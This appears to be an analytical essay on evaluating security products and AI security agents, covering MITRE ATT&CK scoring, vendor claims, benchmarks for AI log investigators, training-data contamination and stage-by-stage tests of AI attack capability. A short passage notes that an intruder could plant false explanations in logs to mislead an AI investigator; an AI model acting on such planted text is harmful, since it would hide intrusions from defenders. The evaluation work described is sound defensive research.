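Suppose a product raises alerts for 50 of the 90 sub-steps in its first run (30 Technique, 5 Tactic and 15 General), with at least one alert in each of the 16 steps. After a day of configuration changes, it raises an alert for every sub-step. The figures below all describe this product.

| What the vendor counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Steps with at least one alert, first run | 16 of 16 = 100% |
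| Sub-steps with any alert, after changes | 90 of 90 = 100% |
| Sub-steps with any alert, first run | 50 of 90 = 56% |
| Sub-steps with a Technique or Tactic alert, first run | 35 of 90 = 39% |

Counting by step is the most lenient method, since a product could score 100 per cent with 16 well-placed alerts. Cynet's *1H 2026 Examination of Cyber Hostility and Operations* criticises an earlier claim of "100% detection" that left out a third of the sub-steps. In the 2021 round, a single action could produce several detections, so dividing detections by sub-steps could give more than 100 per cent.

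Sophos advertises 100 per cent detection for 2025 and explains in a footnote that the figure comes from the run after configuration changes. Of its 90 alerts, 86 were at the Technique level. Trend Micro's *Trend Vision One™ Stacks Up Against Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda* (2025) also gives 100 per cent figures from after configuration changes. Products can reach 100 per cent without such changes too. Palo Alto Networks says that its product did so for technique identification in the two rounds before 2025, and three products reached or came close to 100 per cent in the strict recount of the 2025 results.

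Even under strict scoring, a 100 per cent detection rate does not account for false alarms. MITRE has counted these since 2024 by including harmless activity that should not cause an alert. That year's detection runs included 20 such checks and the protection tests included 30, according to Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024). William Booth, who ran the programme at the time, told CyberScoop that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates.

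Twenty checks are too few to establish that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough for a real network. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless events, the rate at which false alerts far outnumbered true ones in the earlier base-rate example, would pass all 20 about four times in five (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). A clean result is slightly stronger evidence than this suggests, because MITRE picks harmless activity that resembles an attack.

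In 2025 the strict recount found 40 false alarms. The three products with almost perfect detection had none, while another in the top third had 12, and two with below-average detection had nine each. The protection tests included a separate check using only harmless activity, and Forrester reports that Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it. Cybereason advertises "minimal noise from benign activity". Both statements may be accurate, because a product can raise few false alarms in the detection runs and still block something harmless when it has permission to act. For a hospital or a factory, wrongly blocking a program may do more harm than a false alarm.

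The percentage also leaves out the work that alerts create for analysts. Forrester found that CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced a handful of alerts per scenario in 2025, because their products combined related activity into single cases. Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds, although their consoles may hide some of the less serious ones. According to a Forrester count cited by IT-Administrator, one participant raised more than a million alerts over three scenarios in 2024. A product that groups 20 linked actions into one case leaves an analyst much less to do than one that raises 20 separate alerts, but both can get the same credit for every sub-step.

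Prior tuning is the hardest omission to correct. The strict recount removes detections that needed a change during the test, but it does not correct for the months of preparation beforehand. IT-Administrator quotes Brook Chelmo of Exabeam, a competing vendor, on a "MITRE Mode", a configuration made for the test that no customer would use. The size of the effect is unknown, but testers could estimate it by also running an unannounced scenario on the configuration that customers receive.

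SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) repeats three likely explanations that Forrester analyst Allie Mellen gave for vendors' claims of 100 per cent after the 2024 round. In her account, vendors show only the results that suit them, switch on settings that would be unrealistic in a real network, or treat the test as a competition and miss the chance to improve the product.

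### MITRE's case for an open test

Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, defended the programme to Infosecurity Magazine by saying that, before it, other testers each had their own process and scoring, so the results were inconsistent. MITRE works from a shared catalogue, sells no competing product, and publishes its methods and results. After testing, it also publishes the emulation plans, including source code for the tools it wrote, so a customer with enough skill can repeat the attack on its own network.

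The strict recount is good evidence for publishing detailed results. A magazine applied its own rules to the vendors' results and got a median of 33 out of 90, where the advertisements claimed 100 per cent. It could not have done this with only a certificate. However, a published scenario soon stops being a surprise, so MITRE has to build a new one each time. Clancy warns against using the results to follow a product from year to year, since each round has different attackers and a different network.

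Openness also helps vendors improve their products. Crumpton describes the evaluations as purple-teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together to strengthen the defence. For that purpose, the run after configuration changes is the most valuable, because the vendor leaves with a detection it didn't have before. That run is of little use to a buyer who wants to know how the product would cope with an unfamiliar attack. These two aims have always conflicted, and vendors' marketing worsens the conflict by presenting a training exercise as a test of the product.

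### Why vendors left, and what MITRE plans

*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the number of participating vendors fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. (IT-Administrator gives 31 for 2023, counting those that signed up.) Microsoft withdrew in June 2025, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three said they wanted to spend the resources on their own products. Microsoft had used its result to promote its software as recently as December 2024.

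Clancy accepted that the test takes a lot of vendors' time, and added two explanations: MITRE tries to make each round harder than the last and may have gone too far in 2025, and it had stopped holding a yearly forum where vendors helped set the objectives. Vishal Santharam, a product manager at the software company ManageEngine, pointed to the cloud scenario and to the counting of alerts, which MITRE introduced in 2024 and which vendors find hard to tune for.

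Other critics thought the results had become too much about publicity. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, called the tests "vendor theater" and said they had become outdated and too focused on laptops and servers. He also suggested that budget pressure on MITRE gave some vendors a chance to step back. CrowdStrike itself took part in 2025 and advertised 100 per cent detection, 100 per cent protection and no false positives (CrowdStrike, 2025). The complaint about laptops and servers fits the 2025 round less well than earlier ones, since most of the 2025 sub-steps belonged to the scenario that moved into the cloud.

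The withdrawals make the 2025 results harder to interpret. The median of 33 overstates the market's performance if vendors stayed away because they expected to do badly, but understates it if strong vendors left because another perfect score would gain them nothing. Palo Alto Networks' record suggests that the second explanation applies to at least one vendor.

MITRE promised to bring back the vendor forum for 2026. In February 2026 it set up an advisory council for the whole ATT&CK programme, which MITRE (2026) describes as an independent body to support the programme's long-term future. Trifiletti's three principles for the Enterprise 2026 round are more discussion with vendors and practitioners, continued transparency and rigour, and adaptation to new threats. None commits MITRE to a particular change in scoring. Field Effect (2026), a company that monitors customers' networks, announced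 in May that it would take part in the 2026 evaluations, but it probably meant MITRE's separate tests of managed services. As of early December 2026, MITRE does not appear to have published results for Enterprise 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the vendors have returned.

### Two other definitions of success

SE Labs, a British testing company, announced a programme called PIVOT in September 2026. Since July, its staff have been testing products from Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos by imitating state groups and criminal gangs. The company expects to publish results in January 2027. All five vendors have taken part in MITRE's tests before. Palo Alto Networks' decision to join suggests that it objected to the cost or form of MITRE's test, not to outside testing in general.

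PIVOT follows each attack from beginning to end and records what happened after a product detected it. SE Labs wants buyers to be able to tell whether a product only identified malicious activity, interrupted the attack before it did serious harm, or detected the activity but still let the attacker gain higher privileges or reach other machines. In the invented intrusion described earlier, Defence A would do better in MITRE's detection runs. Defence B should do better in PIVOT, although how PIVOT scores products will be clear only when the results appear.

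SE Labs also plans to let analysts from Gartner and Forrester, two research firms that advise technology buyers, check its evidence before publication. This is less open than MITRE's approach, because the analysts may catch errors or unfair judgements, but readers without access to the evidence can't check the results themselves. Vendors will learn about gaps in their products before publication, so by January some customers may already be running improved versions of the tested products.

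*Toughest Test Yet* (2026), a press release from the Austrian testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, reports that 11 of 14 products passed the laboratory's 2026 test of business security software. The best available account of the method is DoNews' *AV-Comparatives 2026企业防护测试揭晓*, a short Chinese news item written by a language model, so its details need some caution. According to DoNews, the test had 50 attack scenarios, some built with AI help, and each had several stages, from phishing to data theft. Products with an overall protection score of at least 92 per cent received the highest certificate.

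If all 50 scenarios counted equally and a product either stopped an attack or didn't, a score of 92 per cent would mean stopping 46 of them. (The real formula may give partial credit for a late block.) That is a respectable result against an opportunist who tries once, but a persistent attacker will try again. If each attempt had an independent 8 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 57 per cent chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.92¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, because the defender learns from each alert and the attacker learns from each failure, but the calculation shows why a protection score is less informative about APTs than about ordinary crime. Certification also doesn't show how the 11 products that passed differ.

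### When nobody announces the test

In all these tests, the vendor knows that an attack is coming and has a strong incentive to prepare. An unannounced red-team exercise removes this advantage. Testers break into an organisation's real network with its leadership's permission, but the staff who run its defences don't know about it. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a report on red-team testing of this kind at two infrastructure operators.

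Such an exercise succeeds when somebody notices the intruders and removes them, so an alert that names the right technique does not count if nobody reads it. The product also runs with the organisation's own settings, old machines and accumulated exceptions, whereas IT-Administrator notes that MITRE's laboratory network has none of that history. An unannounced exercise is therefore the closest of these tests to a real intrusion.

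A red-team exercise on an organisation's own network is a poor way to compare products. Two organisations have different networks, staff and software, and a skilled team will choose a different route into each. If the intruders go unnoticed, the cause could be a poor product, a missing sensor, a badly written exception or a busy analyst. Investigators can often find the cause in a single case, but two cases can't show how often each cause occurs. An organisation learns more from MITRE's raw evaluation data when it is choosing a product, and more from an exercise once it has one.

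### What the results say about AI

Each of these tests measures a whole product, so none can show that AI produced the results. A hand-written rule and a machine-learning detector receive the same Technique category if their alerts contain the same details. Vendors still present their results as evidence for their AI. CrowdStrike credits its "AI-native" platform for its 2025 figures, and Sophos uses the same term.

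The 2025 round made it even harder to separate the effect of AI from other factors. Forrester notes that most vendors used to enter only an EDR tool, but in this round they entered different bundles of modules. Trend Micro combined security software for laptops, networks and cloud services with a tool that looks for weaknesses. Cyberani entered a managed service, in which the provider's own analysts normally watch the alerts. If two such entries get different results, the reason could be a better model, more telemetry or more people. An improvement after configuration changes is even weaker evidence about AI, since the vendor's engineers may have written a new rule overnight.

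In the AV-Comparatives test, AI was used on the attacking side, to help build some of the scenarios. Scoring these scenarios separately could show whether products perform worse against attacks built with AI help, provided the other scenarios were otherwise equally difficult. Separate scores still wouldn't show whether the AI inside a product had helped.

A tester could isolate the AI's contribution by running the same product twice, once with its AI functions on and once with them off, while keeping the attack, the telemetry and the hand-written rules the same. The tester would then compare the sub-steps detected, the false alarms and the analyst time in each run. Vendors have little reason to volunteer for this, because it could show that the older rules produce most of the detections. The comparison is also difficult on a live network, where no two runs leave exactly the same logs, but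 recorded attacks avoid this problem.

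## Testing detectors and AI investigators on recorded attacks

With a recorded attack, a tester can change one part of a defence and rerun the defence on the same logs. Researchers tested learned detectors this way before language models could search logs, and they now test AI investigators this way too.

### Detectors that read activity as a graph

A detector that looks at single events has little evidence of an attack when the attacker uses ordinary tools. For example, an unfamiliar program might read the browser's password file, write a new file and then send data to an outside address. Backup software might do any one of these things. To judge them together, some detectors build a provenance graph, whose nodes are programs, files and network connections and whose links are events such as reading a file or starting a program. In this example, a path leads from the password file through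 the program to the outside address, even if hours pass between the steps.

Some of these systems don't need a trained model. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, mention HOLMES, which relates alerts to the stages of an attack, and NoDoze, which scores an alert against what the same programs and files did in the past. Newer detectors learn from the graph itself. They typically give each node a list of numbers that describes it, then update the list from the node's neighbours:

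new numbers for a node = f(its current numbers, the average of its neighbours' current numbers)

After one round of updating, a program's numbers reflect the files it touched, and after two, they also reflect the other programs that touched those files. Training sets the function f. One way to train the detector is to hide parts of a graph of normal activity and have the model predict them from the rest. In use, the detector gives high scores to activity it predicts badly.

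A new backup program is also hard to predict, so a detector of this kind can mistake it for an intrusion. Tsegai and colleagues note that results can get worse when an attack is new or when harmless activity resembles one.

Much of the testing uses recordings from two projects of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In its Transparent Computing programme, hired attackers broke into machines that recorded their own activity in fine detail. The fifth exercise took place in May 2019, and DARPA released the data in April 2020. Five Directions, a contractor, collected a related set of recordings called OpTC (Operationally Transparent Cyber) in 2019 and released it the next year. Both sets of recordings cover activity on individual machines, so a good score on them does not show that a detector would notice a stolen cloud session.

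In 2025 Tristan Bilot and colleagues published a re-evaluation of the leading graph-based detectors. According to Wang and colleagues, who created APTInvestBench, it shows that a detector's measured performance can change with the unit it judges and the way testers prepare the data.

The unit used for counting can greatly change a detector's score. Suppose a recording of one million events is cut into 100 windows of 10,000 events each, and an attack of 50 events falls entirely in one window. A detector flags that window and one other. Counted by window, it found the attack and half its alerts were right. Counted by event, it flagged 20,000 events, of which only 50, or 0.25 per cent, were malicious. Both figures are correct, but the second is closer to what an analyst would face on opening the alerts.

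Data preparation matters for a similar reason. If a harmless program reads the same file 1,000 times and the tester merges these reads into one event, the detector has 999 fewer chances to raise a false alarm. Two papers can therefore both report results on OpTC that come from quite different tests. The title of the re-evaluation, *Sometimes Simpler Is Better*, also suggests running a simple detector on the same prepared data before crediting a complicated one.

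DUPIN, a detector published in 2026, trains first on unlabelled activity and then on a few labelled attacks, which should help it detect attacks that look nearly normal. But if the labelled attacks and the test attacks come from the same DARPA exercise, a high score may only mean that the detector has learned one red team's habits. Choosing a threshold after seeing the results on a public recording creates a milder version of the same problem.

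After a graph-based detector flags a node, someone still has to work out what happened before and after it, and AI investigators are meant to take over that job. There is little direct evidence on how the two approaches compare. Tsegai and colleagues left graph-based detectors out of their tests because their logs lacked the causal links that such detectors need, and Wang and colleagues plan to add them to APTInvestBench.

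### How APTInvestBench rebuilds an attack

Wang and colleagues screened 6,217 reports on APT groups and built 56 attack scenarios from some of them. The groups include APT29, Lazarus Group, OceanLotus and MuddyWater. For each scenario, the researchers recorded the attacker's reported actions, then filled in details that reports usually omit, such as machines, user names, addresses and times. They also added any steps the software needs for the attack to make sense. Like the OilRig plan, the scenarios therefore mix reported, inferred and invented material. The scenario files document much of this mixture but don't mark the origin of every detail.

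Software from Cisco Talos, a security research group, generated the log records for each scenario and the ordinary activity around it, without anyone carrying out the attacks. When a program starts, the software can record it in several logs with consistent identifiers, as real sensors would. It produced 16.4 million records in 16 formats, with 523 attacker actions that an investigator could try to establish. Generated logs are tidier than real ones, because real sensors drop some records and write others late, and two products may produce conflicting records of the same event.

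The attacks are also short. The median lasts just under three hours and the longest just under 24. The observation windows run from 16 to 90 hours, so the benchmark has no case of a group returning after six weeks.

The investigator starts with three leads, one from the attack and two from harmless activity, and is not told which is which. It can search the logs, open individual records and follow an identifier from one log to another, but it cannot change anything. It may write up to about 50,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce. It then submits a report that lists the attacker's actions and the log records that support each one. An action marked "likely" still counts as a claim, and guesses belong in a separate part of the report.

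In a scenario based on a 2019 intrusion by APT27, a Chinese espionage group, one of the agent's leads is a web request. The agent follows the sender's address to a later request for an unfamiliar web page, then finds in the server's records that the web service created that page. It traces the programs that ran next, one of which leads to an outside connection. It also has to recognise that a nearby security-certificate check is unrelated to the attack.

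### Where the investigations failed

The benchmark's counts separate the three failures described earlier: evidence missing from the logs, evidence the agent's searches didn't return, and evidence the agent found but didn't cite.

The main comparison tested eleven models on ten of the 56 scenarios. The attacks were run under several logging conditions, giving each model 340 chances to establish that an action had occurred. The logs held enough evidence for 278 of these. On average, the models' searches returned sufficient evidence for 44.3 per cent of those 278 actions, and their reports cited sufficient evidence for 25.0 per cent.

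Those averages depend heavily on which models are in the test. Four older models from the Chinese developer MiniMax cited evidence for 4 to 10 per cent of recoverable actions. The other seven averaged about 36 per cent, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reached 48.2 per cent. The table, calculated from the published rates, shows what happened to the 340 chances for six of the models.

| Model | Evidence not in the logs | In the logs, not found | Found, not cited | Cited |
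|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62 | 68 | 76 | 134 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62 | 83 | 78 | 117 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62 | 117 | 46 | 115 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 151 | 42 | 85 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 62 | 148 | 46 | 84 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 62 | 227 | 39 | 12 |

GPT-5.6 Sol found evidence for 34 more actions than GPT-5.5 but cited evidence for only two more. A team using Sol would gain more from better reports than from better searches, unless it switched to Astra, which searches better still. Even Astra missed more actions by not citing evidence it had found than by not finding any.

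Most of these missing citations were complete omissions. In about 80 per cent of Astra's 76 cases, the report cited none of the records relevant to the action. The benchmark counts a record as found when its identifier appears in the search results, even if the agent saw only a shortened preview. The "found, not cited" column therefore probably includes some cases where the agent did not take in the evidence.

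Actions that need two linked records as evidence were much harder to establish than actions that need only one. Across the eleven models, searches returned enough evidence for 60 per cent of single-record actions, and reports cited it for 43 per cent. For two-record actions, the figures were 28 and 12 per cent.

The agents found more evidence than the testers gave them. With complete logs, the searches supplied with the three leads return enough evidence for 16.4 per cent of recoverable actions. MiniMax-M3 raised this to 59.0 per cent and Astra to 80.3 per cent. But the oldest models' reports cited less evidence than the supplied searches had already returned.

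Hardly any investigation was complete. Among the 43 cases with at least three recoverable actions, only Sol cited evidence for every action, and it did so in only two. Astra covered at least half the actions in 44 per cent of these cases. This result is more worrying than the average because a team must know about every foothold to remove an intruder.

The score only checks whether the cited records are enough to establish an action, so a report could cite the right records but misdescribe them. Wang and colleagues reviewed some claims by hand, but they haven't measured the accuracy of whole reports.

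### The same attack with fewer logs

Organisations keep different logs, and some keep them for only a few hours or days. To see how much this matters, Wang and colleagues gave the agents up to seven versions of each attack, with different logs available in each. The last column shows how many of the 75 actions in the ten scenarios an investigator could still establish from the remaining logs.

| Condition | What the agent can search | Actions the logs can establish |
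|---|---|---|
| Full | All records | 97.3% |
| Endpoint-only | Records from laptops and servers | 85.3% |
| Network-only | Records from network equipment | 37.3% |
| Limited retention | 8 hours of endpoint logs, 6 of network and application logs, 4 of perimeter logs | 65.3% |
| Sampling | Endpoint records and about half the groups of related network events | 94.7% |
| Targeted suppression | All records except those needed to establish one chosen action | 85.3% |
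| Matched removal | All records except an equal number of harmless ones | 97.3% |

Among actions that both full and endpoint-only logs could establish, the average share with sufficient citations fell only slightly with endpoint-only logs, from 27.5 to 25.9 per cent. But of the 124 model-and-action pairs that had sufficient citations with full logs, 44 (35.5 per cent) lost them. Another 37 pairs gained them, which offset most of the losses in the average.

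GPT-5.6 Luna shows how misleading the average can be. It cited evidence for 10 of 41 actions when given full logs and 18 when given only endpoint logs, but the 18 did not include five of the original ten. An organisation that switched off its network logs because of the higher score would get a different account of the same intrusion.

Of the 44 losses, 32 happened because the agent didn't find the evidence again, and 12 because it found the evidence but didn't cite it. However, the comparison uses separate runs, and a language model can investigate identical logs differently each time. The researchers tested how much their results depend on the choice of incidents, but not how much those results vary when the same model investigates the same logs twice.

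Matched removal gives a rough idea of that variation. It deletes only harmless records, so the same actions can still be established. Even so, 21 of the 81 pairs (26 per cent) that had sufficient citations under full logs lost them. This figure, calculated from the published counts, covers five scenarios and the endpoint comparison covers six, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that a good part of the 35.5 per cent loss would have occurred anyway. This is a separate problem, because an analyst can't rely on a second run to give the same findings as the first.

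For 32 actions, the supporting records were identical in the full and endpoint logs. MiniMax-M3 found evidence for 62.5 per cent of these actions with full logs and 40.6 per cent with endpoint logs. All five GPT models found more with endpoint logs, perhaps because there was less to search. In a related APT27 run, the agent spent its effort on a web log that no longer existed and never reached the endpoint record it needed. With full logs, the same agent had retrieved that record before it looked at any network data.

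The choice of agent program, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its searches, mattered less. Wang and colleagues ran MiniMax-M3 in four agent programs, and citation coverage ranged from 27 to 32 per cent, with no reliable difference between any two. A simple program called Ref-ReAct found the least evidence but cited 89 per cent of it, and its coverage was slightly higher than that of the others.

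This is a reason for testers to run each investigation several times on logs cut down to match the organisation's own, and to publish the actions established in each run along with the average.

### Questions, alerts and whole incidents

In another benchmark, ExCyTIn-Bench, an AI agent answers questions by querying tables of security logs. The benchmark has eight re-enacted attacks and about 923,000 log rows, and its questions come from a graph that links related log entries. A question with a definite answer is easy to mark, but the agent also learns from the question what to look for, whereas a real investigator often has to work out what to ask.

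The Cyber Defense Benchmark removes that help by having the agent hunt for threats in raw Windows event logs without a set question to answer. This is closer to the position of a defender whose security products have raised no alert, which is what a careful intruder tries to achieve.

ALERT-BENCH covers a smaller and more common decision, whether to pass an alert to a person or dismiss it. The agent is given one alert and searches the surrounding logs before deciding. Tsegai and colleagues replayed a public recording of a four-day laboratory attack through Wazuh, a free security monitoring system, and took 1,247 of the resulting alerts. According to labels in the original data, 225 of these came from the attack.

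They tried five common ways of organising an agent's work, all with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Each dismissed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts. The agents treated empty searches as evidence that nothing had happened. One design, in which each search result guides the next search, dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, against 30.3 per cent when at least one returned something.

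Asking the model to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. In one design, the model wrote and answered checking questions before deciding. This changed 157 decisions, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong. Most missed attacks could be detected from the logs, since 199 of the 225 were each caught by at least one of the five designs.

Tsegai and colleagues then built their own system, AIDA. One agent investigates and commits itself to a decision. A second challenges the decision without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third judges between them, with a stricter standard of evidence for dismissing an alert than for passing it on. AIDA missed 3.1 per cent of attack alerts. Its F1 score was 0.958, against 0.744 for the best of the five earlier designs. F1 combines precision P, the share of escalated alerts that came from the attack, with recall R, the share of attack alerts that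 the system escalated:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

This is a large improvement, but the test may be easier than it looks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from just two detection rules about web-server errors, and neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample. A system that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed all others would beat AIDA without reading any logs, with a precision of 1, a recall of 0.978 and an F1 score of 0.989. The agents weren't given this information about the rules, but the researchers had adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same attack.

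AIDA was also tested on a second recorded attack with more varied behaviour, including data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, with an F1 score of 0.927, which makes it less likely that a simple trick fully explains its performance. It's less clear that AIDA needs three agents. On a sample of 300 alerts, the first agent alone scored 0.917 and the full system scored 0.952. That difference could be due to chance, and the full system used more than five times as many tokens.

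*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), built at Amazon Web Services (AWS), tests whether an AI agent investigates an incident or only rewords the alert, which its developers call "alert parroting". They started from 129 anonymised patterns in AWS's own incident records, replayed these as attacks in test cloud accounts and used a language model to produce variations, for a total of 794 cases. Security engineers then listed the facts that a thorough investigation should uncover, including "novel" ones that don't appear in the alert.

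The paper tests only AWS's own agent, which recognised 97.1 per cent of the attacks and rejected 73.4 per cent of the false alarms. The developers estimate that experienced human analysts recognise 85 to 90 per cent of attacks and reject 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms, but those figures come from everyday operations, not the same cases. The agent found 41.9 per cent of the expected novel facts, so it usually reached the right decision with less than half of the investigation done.

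Some of the figures in *SIR-Bench* are inconsistent. It reports that the agent found at least five novel facts in 68.4 per cent of all attack cases, but the overall share can't exceed the highest share for any of the four types of attack, which is 61.2 per cent. Weighting the figures for each type by the number of cases gives about 45 per cent overall. The same calculation puts the share of novel facts at about 34 per cent, compared with the reported 41.9 per cent. Until AWS publishes the cases, as it plans to, the lower figures are safer to use.

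For malicious programs running on a cloud machine, the agent found only 18.0 per cent of the novel facts and rejected fewer than half of the false alarms. The test gave it only AWS's log of account activity, which doesn't record what happens inside a machine. Under APTInvestBench's distinction, some of these failures would be due to the logs, but SIR-Bench's score doesn't separate them from failures of the agent.

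SOC-bench is the most ambitious and least finished of these projects. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (Cai, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) describes a conceptual design modelled on the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The benchmark has five linked tasks: detecting the attack early, examining the damaged files, tracing stolen data, identifying the attacker and its TTPs, and recommending how to contain the attack. The agents receive incomplete logs, late alerts and complaints from staff who can't open their files. They get no hints about how one task might help with another, and they are scored only on their results.

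Linking the tasks makes the test more realistic, but an agent that misses the attack in the first task may do badly in the next four as a result. A total score would then count one mistake five times.

The table compares the four benchmarks in which the AI starts from alerts or leads, as a security team usually does.

| Benchmark | Task | Source of the answers | Use of ATT&CK | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
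| APTInvestBench | Reconstruct an attack and cite the log records that establish it | Public reports, rebuilt as generated logs | Technique numbers don't count towards the score | GPT-6 Astra cited sufficient evidence for 48.2% of recoverable actions |
| ALERT-BENCH | Dismiss an alert or pass it on | Labels in a recorded laboratory attack | None in the score | AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts (F1 0.958) |
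| SIR-Bench | Judge an alert and find new facts about it | Replayed AWS incident patterns, checked by engineers | None | AWS's agent recognised 97.1% of attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms |
| SOC-bench | Five linked tasks in one ransomware attack | Later investigation of the Colonial Pipeline attack | One task includes reporting the attacker's TTPs | Design only |

The results can't be ranked against one another. ALERT-BENCH's best figure is much higher than APTInvestBench's mainly because deciding whether an alert needs further investigation is easier than proving each action an intruder took.

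These benchmarks make surprisingly little use of ATT&CK, given how much threat reporting depends on it. Leaving technique numbers out of the score avoids the disputes over labels and the version changes that affect other tests, but it also means a defender can't easily see which techniques an AI investigator handles badly. APTInvestBench comes closest to showing this, because it also breaks down some results by the attacker's aim. Astra cited evidence for 48 per cent of the recoverable actions that involved running programs and 67 per cent of those that involved communicating with infected machines. The second group had only 15 chances, so the gap may not mean much.

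### Attacks the model may remember

A model can score well on a benchmark based on a well-known intrusion without having the skills being tested, because its training data may include reports, conference talks and step-by-step solutions covering that intrusion.

Claude Opus 4.8's score on Splunk's competition questions without any logs is one example of a model answering from memory. Kassianik and colleagues also found that the number of answers recovered this way varied widely between models. This variation is a more serious problem than inflated scores, because a model can rise in the ranking just because its training data included the solutions. If every model remembered the same amount, scores would be too high but the ranking might still be right.

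The researchers blocked web searches that might lead to published solutions, but a search filter can't remove what a model already knows. They also gave the models the earlier steps of the case for 23 of the 31 questions, following the competition's own order. This makes the test closer to continuing someone else's investigation than to starting one, so even a score without any memorised answers would not measure how well a model starts an investigation on its own.

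APTInvestBench is better protected, because an agent's report earns credit only by citing records that its searches returned, not a remembered article. But a model can still use what it remembers to decide what to search for. If the rebuilt logs keep a file name from the original report on the attack, a model that recognises the name already knows roughly what the attacker did next. Wang and colleagues hide the name of the incident from the agents. But the six dated scenarios in their main comparison run from 2014 to 2023, and the tested models are much newer, so their training data may include reports on those attacks.

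SOC-bench is a clear example of this problem. One of its design principles is that the AI should know no more than the human team knew at the time. However, the Colonial Pipeline attack was worldwide news in 2021, and US authorities publicly named the criminal group DarkSide. An agent that recognises the company's network could correctly identify the attacker without analysing any logs.

A run without the logs, like the one Kassianik and colleagues did, shows how much a model can answer from memory alone. It won't detect what the model recalls only when it sees a familiar file name. To check for that, a tester can consistently change every name, address and date in a copy of the logs, then compare the model's scores on the original and the copy. If the score is lower on the altered copy, recognition was probably helping. The most reliable remedy is to test on an incident that happened after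 the model's training ended, but such incidents are scarce and don't stay new for long.

### Tidy backgrounds and few attacks

The number of false alarms a system raises depends heavily on the ordinary activity around an attack, which varies greatly between benchmarks. In ALERT-BENCH, three rules produced 96 per cent of the harmless alerts, mostly for successful email logins and routine network connections. AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, about 1 per cent. SIR-Bench deliberately uses false alarms that look suspicious, such as legitimate administration that resembles an attack, and AWS's agent wrongly accepted about 27 per cent of them as real. Most of that gap probably comes from the choice of background activity, although the two systems also differ.

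Attacks make up 18 per cent of ALERT-BENCH's alerts and 60 per cent of SIR-Bench's cases, so neither benchmark has a realistic base rate. APTInvestBench has a low share of attack records, but its background activity is generated. Real networks accumulate forgotten scripts, unusual permissions and staff workarounds over years. Generated activity follows patterns specified in advance, which may make an attack easier for an agent to spot.

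A benchmark with many alerts or scenarios can also cover few attacks. ALERT-BENCH's main test has 1,247 alerts but one attack, and most of its attack alerts come from two noisy scans of a website. SIR-Bench has about six variations of each original pattern. APTInvestBench has 56 scenarios, but its model comparison uses ten, which come from nine separate incidents.

A model's ranking can depend on which incidents are in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's citation coverage was 11.5 points higher than MiniMax-M3's. But when Wang and colleagues repeatedly redrew the set of incidents at random, the difference in 95 per cent of the draws fell between 23.6 points in Sol's favour and 1.3 points in MiniMax-M3's. A buyer choosing between two models whose scores are closer than these would do better to test both on the organisation's own past incidents.

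### An attacker who never reacts

None of these recordings includes an opponent who responds to the investigation. APTInvestBench's targeted suppression imitates an intruder who deletes logs, but the researchers choose which records to delete before the agent begins. An intruder who noticed the search could delete whatever the agent was about to look for. The intruder could also write a false explanation into a log to mislead the model, as in the attacks on AI systems that ATLAS catalogues. Begimher and colleagues leave tests of that kind to future work.

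The lack of a live opponent matters most for SOC-bench's last task, in which the agent recommends how to contain the attack. If the agent recommends cutting off a compromised server, the recording can't show whether the intruder would have carried on from another machine.

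## Measuring AI attackers stage by stage

Unlike a recorded attack, an AI attacker can react to a defence. Before using one in place of an APT, a tester needs to know how much of an intrusion it can carry out by itself. Evaluators measure this by dividing an intrusion into stages, much as ATT&CK divides attacker behaviour into tactics, and checking which stages the attacker completes. Some test one stage at a time, while others test a whole chain, in which the attacker has to gain at each stage what it needs for the next.

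### One stage or the whole chain

In a single-stage test, the evaluator gives the attacker whatever it would have gained in earlier stages, such as a login on one machine. The tasks are short, so an evaluator can run hundreds of them, and a failure points to a particular weakness. But a model that does well at each stage separately may still fail when the stages are linked, because it then also has to decide what to do next, keep track of the accounts and machines it controls, and recover from its own mistakes.

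Small weaknesses multiply along a chain. Suppose a chain has 32 steps and the attacker gets past each one with the same probability p. It then finishes with probability p³². To finish 30 per cent of the time it needs p = 0.963, and to finish 60 per cent of the time it needs p = 0.984. A gain of two points per step would double the finish rate, and a single-stage test with a few dozen tasks could easily miss it. (Real steps differ in difficulty and models can retry, so this is only an illustration.)

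An attacker that gets stuck at an early stage of a chain never reaches the later ones. This happened in Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026 because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. The result therefore gives little evidence of how well the model can attack industrial equipment. The reason a model gets stuck can also be unclear. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the model may lack the hacking skill for a particular step or be unable to sustain a long plan.

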